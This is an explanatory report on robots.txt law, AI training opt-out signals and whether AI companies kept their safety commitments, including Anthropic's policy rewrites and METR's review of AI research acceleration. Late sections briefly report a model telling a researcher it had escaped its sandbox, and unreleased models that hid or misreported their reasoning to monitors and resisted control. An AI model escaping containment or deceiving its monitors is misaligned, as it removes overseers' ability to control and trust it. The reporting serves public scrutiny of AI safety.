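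It is hard to tell whether licensing deals have reduced scraping. A deal can increase a company's crawling by giving it permission. *The Wall Street Journal*'s robots.txt, for example, allows three OpenAI crawlers because of a licensing deal. A more useful test is whether companies without a deal stop taking the pages. The estimated size of the brokers' business suggests that many buyers still get articles without paying the publisher, but it doesn't show how many of these buyers are AI developers, or whether there would be more buyers without the deals.

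### Whether ignoring robots.txt breaks American law

American courts have given little help to site owners who had only a robots.txt file. LinkedIn tried to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, to stop hiQ Labs from collecting information from members' public profiles. *The Liabilities of Robots.txt* (Chang and He, 2025) recounts that hiQ had disregarded LinkedIn's robots.txt. In 2022 a federal appeals court sided with hiQ on the hacking law at a preliminary stage, largely because anyone could view the pages without a password. The court added that owners could still sue for breach of contract, copyright infringement or trespass. Later that year, the trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, which it had accepted.

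The clearest ruling on robots.txt itself came in December 2025, in a case that Ziff Davis, the publisher of CNET and PCMag, brought against OpenAI. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids bypassing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Ziff Davis argued that its robots.txt files were such a measure and that OpenAI had bypassed them by ignoring them. Judge Sidney Stein, of the federal court in Manhattan, dismissed this claim. He compared robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass, since a crawler needs no key or permission to get past the file.

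Judge Stein's reasoning fits the technical standard, under which the rules do not authorise access. His ruling doesn't decide whether OpenAI was entitled to copy the articles. But it means that an owner who wants the protection of this part of the law has to put up a real barrier, which gives publishers another reason to stop relying on requests.

Reddit made different legal claims against two AI companies. It sued one of them, Anthropic, in a California court in June 2025. Its claims included breach of its user agreement, and it alleged that Anthropic's bots had visited Reddit more than 100,000 times after the company said it had stopped them. The suit did not depend on copyright in the posts, which mostly belongs to the users who wrote them.

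That October, Reddit sued Perplexity and three scraping companies, including SerpApi, under the same law that Ziff Davis had used. The barrier Reddit alleged was Google's technical protection for its search results, from which it said the scrapers had taken Reddit posts. Reddit says it created a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and that the post's text appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours. Both complaints give only Reddit's side. In both, Reddit sought legal claims that don't require robots.txt to be binding.

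Chang and He argue that robots.txt can sometimes be binding because it can form a contract. In their view, a site owner who posts the file makes an offer to anyone who sends a crawler, and the crawler's operator accepts by fetching the pages, much as a driver accepts a car park's terms by paying at the machine. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), an American appeals court held that a company can accept terms without clicking "I agree" if it knows the terms and takes the benefit anyway.

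A contract also requires each side to give something of value. Chang and He point out that a search crawler brings the site attention and visitors. A training crawler, the kind most owners want to refuse, brings much less of either. They also note that the pages are valuable, but those are what the site gives the crawler.

*Register.com*'s requirement that the company know the terms would also reward operators for not checking robots.txt. An operator whose crawler reads the file and disobeys it might be bound, while one whose crawler never requests it could say it knew of no terms. Chang and He acknowledge that a court must settle the contract question, and they also propose that site owners sue careless operators for negligence.

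Failing to use robots.txt can also hurt an owner. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a federal court in Nevada found that an author had in effect given Google permission to show stored copies of his pages, because he knew how to prevent it and chose not to. Chang and He read the case as requiring an owner who objects to crawling to say so in robots.txt. If other courts agree, an owner's failure to object in the file would carry more legal weight than a crawler's decision to ignore it.

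The courts have not yet decided the central question of whether training on articles without permission infringes copyright. In early September 2026, both sides in the publishers' litigation against OpenAI asked for a ruling without a trial, according to *AI's promise does not justify using any means to build it* (Kint, 2026). Kint, who heads the trade body Digital Content Next, argues that winning a technological race does not excuse copying that harms the people who made the work. OpenAI relies on fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without a licence.

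Newly unsealed material in *The New York Times*'s case may matter more than any robots.txt file, because it concerns the newspaper's paywall. *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reports that the material could encourage more lawsuits and strengthen publishers' position in licensing talks. The word "eviscerates" is too strong before a judge has ruled. But a paywall is at least meant to keep people out, and Judge Stein found that robots.txt does not do that.

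### The European opt-out

European Union law gives a machine-readable refusal a legal effect that it lacks in the United States. A 2019 copyright directive lets anyone who has lawful access to material copy it for text and data mining, which means automated analysis. This is generally taken to include AI training. The permission doesn't apply if the rights holder has reserved the right to make such copies "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means". Research organisations have a separate permission that rights holders can't refuse.

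A German case tested how a site owner has to refuse automated copying. In 2021 LAION, a non-profit that publishes lists of images for training AI models, downloaded a photograph by Robert Kneschke from a photo agency's website. The agency's terms prohibited automated programs. Kneschke sued, and a Hamburg court ruled for LAION in September 2024 on the ground that it was doing research.

In December 2025 Hamburg's higher regional court dismissed Kneschke's appeal. It held that the general permission also covered LAION, because he had not shown that software in 2021 could understand a refusal written in ordinary sentences. Prose terms of this kind had helped LinkedIn against hiQ in California. The court did not decide whether a refusal in prose would be enough for today's AI, which can read it easily, and it allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

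The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, adopts robots.txt, the obvious way to make a refusal machine-readable. In the copyright chapter, companies that sign promise that their training crawlers, and any that others run on their behalf, will read and follow robots.txt. They also promise to respect other widely adopted machine-readable refusals and not to get round paywalls. The code encourages those that run search engines to make sure that refusing AI training doesn't harm a site's place in search results.

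Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in 2025, while Meta refused. The promise covers crawlers run on a company's behalf, so hiring a scraper to collect training data no longer avoids the rule, as it could under the companies' own policies. The promise doesn't clearly cover old copies from Common Crawl, and it doesn't cover fetchers that load pages to answer a question.

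Some of the people who built the early web oppose giving robots.txt this role. In *prevent robots.txt entries from becoming law*, a July 2025 message to an IETF mailing list, Internet Archive founder Brewster Kahle wrote that he and others had for decades fought off attempts to write robots.txt into American law (Kahle, 2025). He argued that adding AI preferences to the standard would invite lawmakers to try again and turn the file into "a tool for monetizing the internet".

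His best argument is that robots.txt often doesn't express what the owner wants. A technician adds a rule for a temporary problem, and nobody removes it afterward. Kahle recalled a deputy librarian at the Library of Congress who wanted to remove a rule that kept crawlers away from a collection of public domain works, but couldn't get it done, even though the rule wasn't library policy. And on large platforms, the company controls the file, not the people who wrote the posts.

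The contradictory and miswritten files that Cui and colleagues found support Kahle, since a law that enforced robots.txt would enforce these mistakes too. He also has a stake in this, because his archive crawls the web and has stopped following robots.txt on some sites. He proposed leaving AI out of the standard and letting people use the file voluntarily. But the opt-out was already law in Europe, and without an agreed signal, courts would have to decide case by case what counts as opting out.

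### The shared training signal

The IETF set up a group called AI Preferences in January 2025 to agree on such a signal. Its members are writing two documents. Keller and Thomson (2026), in *AI Preference Vocabulary*, define the uses that an owner can accept or refuse. Illyes and Thomson (2026), in *AI Preference Attachment*, specify how to attach these choices to web pages, including through a new kind of line in robots.txt:

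```
User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

An owner who posts this allows every crawler but refuses AI training. The definitions have been harder to settle than the format. Search Engine Land's *New web standards could redefine how AI models use your content* lists four categories in the group's 2025 drafts: search, AI training, generative AI training and all automated processing. According to Cooper's *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026), the group had nearly agreed by November 2026 on how to define AI training and search, but was still arguing about how to define the use of pages in AI answers.

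On 30 October 2026, four companies moved ahead without waiting for the group. Kevin Kelley, who works on standards at Anthropic, submitted a different proposal to the IETF, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all announced that they would support it. The draft gives this example:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The first line names a purpose where robots.txt would normally name a crawler. The other two lines work as usual, so the owner refuses AI training on the whole site except for the press kit. Kelley stresses in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* that the proposal adds no new grammar. This gives it a practical advantage over the Content-Usage line. Sasson (2026) notes in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that Google's software discards lines it doesn't recognise but can already read a group with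 an unfamiliar name.

Sasson points out that the asterisk group never applies to the new signal. So a newspaper whose file already bars every bot from every page still expresses no shared training preference until it adds the new group.

The companies' announcements differ on when they will honour the entry and what it refuses:

| Company | When it will honour the entry | What the entry refuses |
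|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No date in its announcement; work on support had begun by 30 October 2026 | Training |
| Google | Early 2027 | Training, and use in Gemini answers that draw on web pages |
| Microsoft | From 1 February 2027 | Training; owners refuse use in AI answers separately |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | "Foundational generative AI training" |

Google's entry has a wider effect because Google will treat it as a rule against Google-Extended, which also covers these Gemini answers, according to *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026). If a publisher wants to refuse training but still appear in AI answers, the same three lines would therefore be safe at Microsoft but could remove it from Gemini answers at Google. The lines don't affect ordinary search rankings at either company.

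OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls the signal a "voluntary effort", and OpenAI promises in it to keep honouring rules for its individual crawlers. It doesn't explain what "foundational" training excludes, or what OpenAI will do if a site refuses training through the new entry but allows GPTBot. The company says it will give details when it puts the signal into effect.

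Microsoft's change could end restrictions that some site owners set years ago, if those owners miss the news. Sites have been able to limit Microsoft's use of their pages in AI with two older tags, NoArchive and NoCache. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* that owners who use these tags must set new preferences by 1 March 2027 to keep their restrictions. Temporary controls for refusing use in AI answers open on 15 December 2026 and expire on 30 September 2027.

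Meta has not agreed to support the signal. Its spokesperson Andy Stone said only that the company strongly supports publishers' ability to express preferences (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*).

Publishers' advocates object both to how the companies backed the draft and to what it says. Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers that works on standards, told Digiday that announcing support before the IETF had reviewed the draft was "the antithesis" of how standards should work. Cooper explains that Kelley's draft has no official standing, since anyone can submit one and people submit more than a thousand a year. But she expects that support from four large companies could make it the standard in practice, whatever the IETF decides.

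Springer also objects that the draft treats training as permitted unless the owner refuses. Robots.txt has always worked this way, and so does the EU opt-out. The objection is stronger for AI because the owner may not learn about the new use until after the crawler has taken the pages. Nottingham and Krishnan report that participants at the 2024 workshop worried about material people had posted before they had heard of AI models.

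Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that sells advertising for independent websites, called the signal "window dressing" but still thought publishers should use it, as "one other arrow to put in your quiver". None of the four companies has promised in connection with it to stop buying pages from scrapers or using Common Crawl. Abu-Fadel also cites a count of about a billion requests that the four companies' crawlers made to more than 50 publishers' sites over 30 days, of which only 0.15% were for robots.txt. That low percentage is not evidence that the companies ignore the file, because it still amounts to about 1.5 million requests, or an average of up to 1,000 a day for each site, and a crawler needs to check the file only about once a day. The average could, however, hide one company that does ignore it.

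The harder problem, which site owners already have with Google-Extended, is that nobody outside the companies can see whether they comply. The workshop's participants named the lack of any way to monitor compliance as the greatest source of distrust. They also broadly agreed to leave enforcement and auditing out of the IETF's initial work.

### Why rivals made a new voluntary promise

The four companies gave up something that had probably become less valuable to them. A refusal affects only future training, and their existing models were already trained on years of pages. At the 2024 workshop, an AI company said "there are plenty of tokens available" even if many sites opted out. Cooper notes that the industry has shifted its attention from training on pages to using them in answers, which the signal doesn't cover. She finds it striking that the signal contains no search preference, even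 though its supporters include Google and Microsoft, which run almost the whole web search market.

Legal pressure also helps explain the timing. Google's nine months under the British order end around March 2027, and it plans to support the signal in early 2027. It had already said in its post *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* that it was talking to regulators, including the CMA. The EU code had committed all four companies to respecting machine-readable refusals, and a single agreed format makes that existing duty easier to carry out. Meta, which refused to sign the code, is also the company that has not backed the signal. This pattern fits a legal explanation, but with only five companies it could be a coincidence. The British order also does not bind Microsoft, OpenAI or Anthropic.

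The companies may also have wanted to shape the rules before anyone else did. A signal that allows training by default is better for them than a law requiring consent, and it gives publishers a reason to lift network blocks that also stop search crawlers. OpenAI has not conceded that it needs permission. On the day it announced its support, it also published an article titled *Fair use benefits everyone*.

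Acting together further reduced the disadvantage of honouring a general refusal. If only one company honoured it, its rivals could keep training on the pages that company had given up. When four take part, each loses roughly the same pages, although Meta and the Chinese developers can still use them. The same reasoning would support a shared signal for AI answers, where publishers lose readers and companies need fresh pages every day. Of the four, only Microsoft announced a separate control for that use in October, and it warned site owners that refusing could make their sites less visible in its AI products.

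## What became of AI companies' safety commitments

The four companies behind the shared training signal had made voluntary promises before. By October 2026, the White House pledge was more than three years old and the Seoul pledge more than two, long enough to sort the main promises by outcome.

In the table below, a promise is kept if the company fulfilled it on time, and kept late if the company did so after it was due. A promise is rewritten if the company changed the wording to require less of itself, and broken if the company failed to act while the wording was still in force.

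| Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Seoul signatories: publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Some kept it, xAI finished late, and at least eight of twenty apparently broke it |
| Google: report on the safety of major new models | Kept late for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Anthropic: test its models every three months | Kept three days late in 2024, then rewritten |
| OpenAI: release no model above a set level of risk | Rewritten in April 2025 |
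| Anthropic: pause if its safeguards are not ready | Rewritten in February 2026 |
| Anthropic: add safeguards against help with biological weapons | Kept in May 2025, just after a change to the security requirement |
| OpenAI: add safeguards to a model that might be Critical | Kept in August 2026, by OpenAI's own account |
| Anthropic: recognise when AI has doubled its pace of progress | Kept in November 2026, possibly late |

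Half the rows are about Anthropic, partly because it keeps a public log of changes to its policy and has used it to admit shortfalls. A company that published less would look better in a table like this.

### What the audits measured

The most thorough audit of the White House pledge is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), in which Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories: the original seven, eight that joined in September 2023, and Apple, which joined in July 2024.

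The researchers divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using phrases from the pledge. The promise to guard model weights became three indicators, for example, one of which was whether the company had a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. A company scored 1 on an indicator if the researchers found public documents from the company, available by the end of 2024, showing that it had done what the phrase described, and 0 otherwise. Two researchers scored every case separately and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

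Companies satisfied 53% of the 30 indicators on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored 13%.

Companies scored highest, averaging 92%, on marking sound and images as AI-generated. That average is inflated because the researchers gave full marks to the many companies that made no models that produce sound or images. The eight that made such models averaged 84%. Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. (One passage of the paper gives 22.9%, but the company scores in the paper average 17%.) The second-lowest average, 34%, was for the promise to encourage outsiders to report flaws.

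All 16 companies published something about what their models could do, and Wang and colleagues point out that the market already rewards this. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing information with the government. This pattern resembles the early history of robots.txt, when search engines gave up little by following the rules.

The audit scored companies only on what they had made public, a limit the researchers acknowledge. Only one of the eight promises required companies to publish anything, so a company that kept its excellent security secret would score zero. A score of 1 doesn't prove good conduct either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material. Scoring companies this way is like judging crawlers by what their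 operators publish about them, without checking server logs.

The scores also can't show that the pledge changed what companies did. The seven original signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%, though both groups had more than 15 months to publish their documents. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises fitted the first group's existing business practices better.

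A newer assessment, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers more than the White House pledge. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, graded nine companies on the index's 37 indicators, four of which concern safety frameworks.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
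| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the institute's conclusion that the largest companies had weakened key commitments. The overall grades are poor evidence for this, because they also cover matters such as current harms, and Anthropic's and Google's grades did not change. Changes in the companies' own policies are better evidence.

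### Missing and late documents

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is unusually easy to check because it had a deadline, the French summit of February 2025. A year after the summit, GovAI counted twelve companies with frameworks, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had none that it recognised. Some of these may have published narrower documents that they would say were enough, but any that did not broke the promise.

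Mistral signed the safety commitments and DeepSeek did not, yet both got an F for safety frameworks in the 2026 index, so signing seems to have changed little at Mistral.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft on the day the summit opened. The draft covered only future models that the company was not yet developing, and xAI said it would produce a revised version within three months. That date passed in May without one. xAI released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time, in July 2025 and published the finished framework in August. It therefore kept the promise about six months after the Seoul deadline and three months after its own. The company did not publicly acknowledge missing the May date when it passed.

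Google's delay was shorter. On 25 March 2025 it released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a safety report. About three weeks later it published a short model card, which describes a model and its tests, and at the end of April it published a fuller one. Google said the first release was an experiment to gather feedback and that it would publish the documents when the model became generally available. In August, sixty British lawmakers accused the company of violating the Seoul pledge. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

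The White House pledge promised reports on major new models and set no deadline, so Google had some room to argue. But the public could already use the model in March. If it had been dangerous, calling it experimental would not have protected anyone, and the report would have come after people most needed it. "Kept late" is a fair description of the pledge. The label "experimental" gave Google grounds to delay the report, roughly as "user-triggered" gave OpenAI grounds to exempt its fetcher from robots.txt.

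### How companies rewrote their promises

OpenAI's first safety framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower with safeguards in place. The April 2025 version added an exception. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI attached conditions to any adjustment. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, which it presented as a way to avoid a race to the bottom.

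The conditions make the exception narrower than critics sometimes suggest, but the requirement to have stronger safeguards than a rival is easy to meet if the rival has none. The main limit is therefore the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition. In the one case where OpenAI is known to have come near its highest threshold, the Astra tests of August 2026, it tightened its controls.

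Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped the commitment in its original policy of September 2023 to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the required safety standard. The new policy, version 3.0, separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

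The company cites a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to society depends on every developer, and that if a careful one stops while others continue, the least careful will determine how fast AI develops. The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

Suppose, to illustrate what this argument requires, that each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If one developer pauses and removes its own risk, the total falls to 34%. The pause would leave the world no safer only if it raised each of the other four developers' risk from 10% to a little over 12%, which would bring the total back to 41%.

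A pause by one company can easily be useful, but it can also backfire, depending on how much it changes other companies' behaviour, which is hard to know in advance. Anthropic had not tested this by pausing, and it rewrote its promise before the promise had made it lose the lead. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while others pressed on without strong protections, "has not yet arisen".

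Version 3.0 also added a requirement that Anthropic publish Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models and explain why it thinks the benefits justify them. Anthropic must also publish a roadmap of safety goals that it will grade itself against, though it says these are not "hard commitments". In an appendix, it promises to follow the industry recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. In version 3.2, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company's mission, the power to approve its choice of outside reviewers.

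The rewrite therefore gave outsiders more to read but removed the rule that would have forced the company to stop. This might be an improvement for someone who mainly worried that Anthropic would mislead itself about a risk, but it is clearly a loss for someone who worried that Anthropic would see the risk and go ahead anyway. Anthropic later clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, which any company can do without a policy.

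Anthropic had also adjusted smaller rules. When it replaced the first version of its policy in October 2024, it listed several places where it had not met that version's exact requirements. It had completed one round of tests three days after the three-month limit. Some tests had left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as taking the best of several attempts. In one area, the tests had not been designed to provide the safety margin the policy called for.

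Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models much riskier, and a three-day delay is trivial. It responded by extending the interval between tests to six months because it thought rushing made the testing worse, which may well be right. But under the new interval, a test done after five months would no longer count as late.

Anthropic has published nine versions of the policy in under three years, five of them in 2026. Several changes made the policy stricter or clearer, so the number of versions alone isn't a sign of bad faith. But anyone checking whether the company kept a promise has to find out which version was in force at the time.

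### Thresholds that changed what companies did

The best evidence that safety frameworks can bind a company comes from cases in which it reached a threshold and then did something expensive.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stronger set of protections, which it calls ASL-3. It applied them as a precaution because it could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could significantly help a person with a basic scientific education make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model could do this.

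ASL-3 covers both how the model is used and how its weights are protected from theft. To limit use, separate AI programs called classifiers check conversations for help with such weapons and block it. Anthropic also looks for ways around the block and pays outsiders to report them. The classifiers take computing power to run, and they sometimes block harmless questions from scientists, who are paying customers. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic still promises protections at least as strong as these.

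The security half is less impressive. On 14 May 2025, eight days before the release, Anthropic changed a footnote in its policy. Until then, the security standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under the influence of a state. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders, so the standard no longer covered an expert employee who planned to steal the weights for money.

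Anthropic called this a minor revision. It may have believed that no company could reliably stop such a person, and the change doesn't prove that it would have failed the old standard. But Anthropic loosened the security standard in the week before it had to meet it. It then met the revised standard, and it kept its promise about use, which it had not changed.

OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025. It treated ChatGPT Agent as having High ability in biology, without definitive evidence that it did, and switched on the safeguards its framework required. The August 2026 slowdown over Astra was a much greater sacrifice, since it delayed the company's largest planned training run of its kind.

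Companies have also withheld models when their policies did not clearly require it. In April 2026, Anthropic decided that its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too dangerous for general release, mainly because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their systems first. Kai Williams, in an article reprinted in Fred Talks (2026), reports that an early version of the model emailed the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman to say it had broken out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it during tests.

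The capability thresholds in Anthropic's July 2026 policy cover chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage important work, and automated research. None specifically covers cyberattacks. The decision on Mythos Preview is therefore good evidence that Anthropic will give up sales when it sees a serious danger, but weaker evidence that its written policy made it do so. The company could reverse such a decision without changing any document.

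### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

Most capability thresholds concern what someone else might do with a model, but Anthropic also has one for what its models do inside the company. If AI speeds up AI research enough, dangerous abilities of every kind could develop faster than anyone can prepare for them.

Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates progress. To meet the second condition, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automation is responsible for a substantial part of the doubling.

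Doubling the rate of progress is much harder than doubling a researcher's output. In Anthropic's example, the company triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its methods in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would mean making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain. If computing power still only tripled, the methods would have to become 27 times as efficient, which normally takes three years.

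To triple the pace of research, researchers have to work more than three times as fast, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Under the simple assumption that labour and experiments matter equally and only labour gets faster, research triples when labour speeds up ninefold (the square root of 9 is 3). *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses this reasoning to estimate that labour would have to become about four to nine times as fast to double progress at first, and perhaps ten times as fast to sustain it.

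In April, Anthropic noted that the policy's February 2026 wording could be read as either doubling progress or doubling researchers' productivity, and specified the first. It said the clarification did not significantly change the policy's substance. But if Cotra's estimate is even roughly right, the two thresholds are far apart, and Anthropic chose the one it would reach later.

METR (2026), an outside reviewer, examined the part of Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February, in which the company argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. Anthropic based this partly on a staff survey. METR objected to the small sample and how the questions were asked, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

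Anthropic's next Risk Report appeared in August 2026. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

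In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

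Anthropic's best estimate was below two, so the public sentence was not a lie, but it left out the uncertainty that mattered most to anyone watching that threshold. Accelerations of 1.97 and 2.03 are practically the same, and nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to tell them apart.

METR published that review alongside its own larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between August and October, Anthropic had given METR test scores for unreleased models, figures on training, and interviews with researchers. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on tasks with clear instructions and gradable results about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

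Some of the coverage left out that qualification. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Researchers also have to choose which problems are worth working on, which METR's measure covers much less well.

The estimate is uncertain even for well-specified tasks. Brinsa reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many tests rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions about how hard the tests are gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR's team would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

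METR also judged that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase in the rate of progress. If the rate had doubled, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old rate. The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. In informal polls, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence, though it is close to the tenfold gain in labour that Cotra's reasoning suggests.

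Readers could not check most of this for themselves. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might help rival companies speed up. METR could disclose that a redaction had affected a finding, but not what Anthropic had redacted.

Safety is a real argument for these redactions. If faster AI research is dangerous, so is publishing how to achieve it. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a given redaction serves. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check and that the details were commercially sensitive. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

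Outsiders who saw only Anthropic's public releases could have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone were consistent with a single jump at Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress. The unreleased models made the case for a lasting acceleration much more convincing. A newspaper can at least find a crawler in its own server logs, whereas METR needed Anthropic's permission to see the evidence.

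The terms of such permission also vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined a different part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. However, they worked only from the company's internal report, without the wider access that METR had for its study of acceleration.

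In early November, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told investors in its S-1 registration filing that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold. METR published its findings on 5 November. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, wrote the next day that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended S-1 that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Under the policy, an expectation is enough, so the statement doesn't contradict the August report. Anthropic also did not concede that METR was right about its existing models. If those models did meet the threshold by mid-July, the company recognised it almost four months late.

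### What meeting the threshold required

Under Anthropic's current policy, the consequences are mostly further safety work, and the company is not required to stop training or withhold a model. It plans to complete ambitious security research projects. It will log all critical AI development activities and use AI to search the logs for threats, including suspicious behaviour by its staff and models. It will also examine its models' behaviour systematically and improve its own testing of its safeguards until it finds more weaknesses than outsiders do through its bug bounty programme. It must publish the results in Risk Reports reviewed by at least one disinterested outside expert.

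Some of this had begun before the announcement. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had launched the security research projects, and METR had been reviewing parts of Anthropic's Risk Reports since the first one. The next Risk Report should show how much progress the company has made on the rest.

The policy recommends much more for the industry as a whole. At this threshold, a developer should be able to make a strong case that even a leading state's spies could not steal and misuse its models, and that no insider, including the chief executive, could use them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic has not promised to meet this standard unilaterally.

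Under the original policy, a company that reached a new level without adequate protections would have had to pause. It is impossible to say whether Anthropic's protections in November 2026 would have been adequate under that policy, because the later versions no longer define the old levels in the same way. But the old wording would have required somebody at Anthropic to decide whether they were. The February rewrite removed that requirement nine months before the company declared the threshold met.

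### Doubts about releasing the strongest models

Two weeks after Anthropic's announcement, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources described the internal debates to Mills. They said researchers had found these models difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some models hid their reasoning or gave false accounts of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

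Several employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. The sources were anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to speak to a reporter, so the article can't show how common these views are. Their fears are still informative, because they had seen the models and did not trust the policies their employers had written for this situation to determine what executives would do.

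An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

One option under discussion was to keep future frontier models for internal use. A company that withholds a model from customers can still use it to write code and run experiments, which helps it build the next one faster. It could therefore keep a promise not to release a dangerous model and still retain much of the model's value. The model would also still pose risks. According to Mills, unreleased models were responsible for some of the most serious safety incidents of the year, including the attack on Hugging Face.

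Anthropic's spokesperson made the same point, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company had delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for a recent model in order to improve security. A delay at that stage sets the company back more than a release delay of the same length, because it has no new model to use in the meantime.

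## Laws and outside pressure behind the safety commitments

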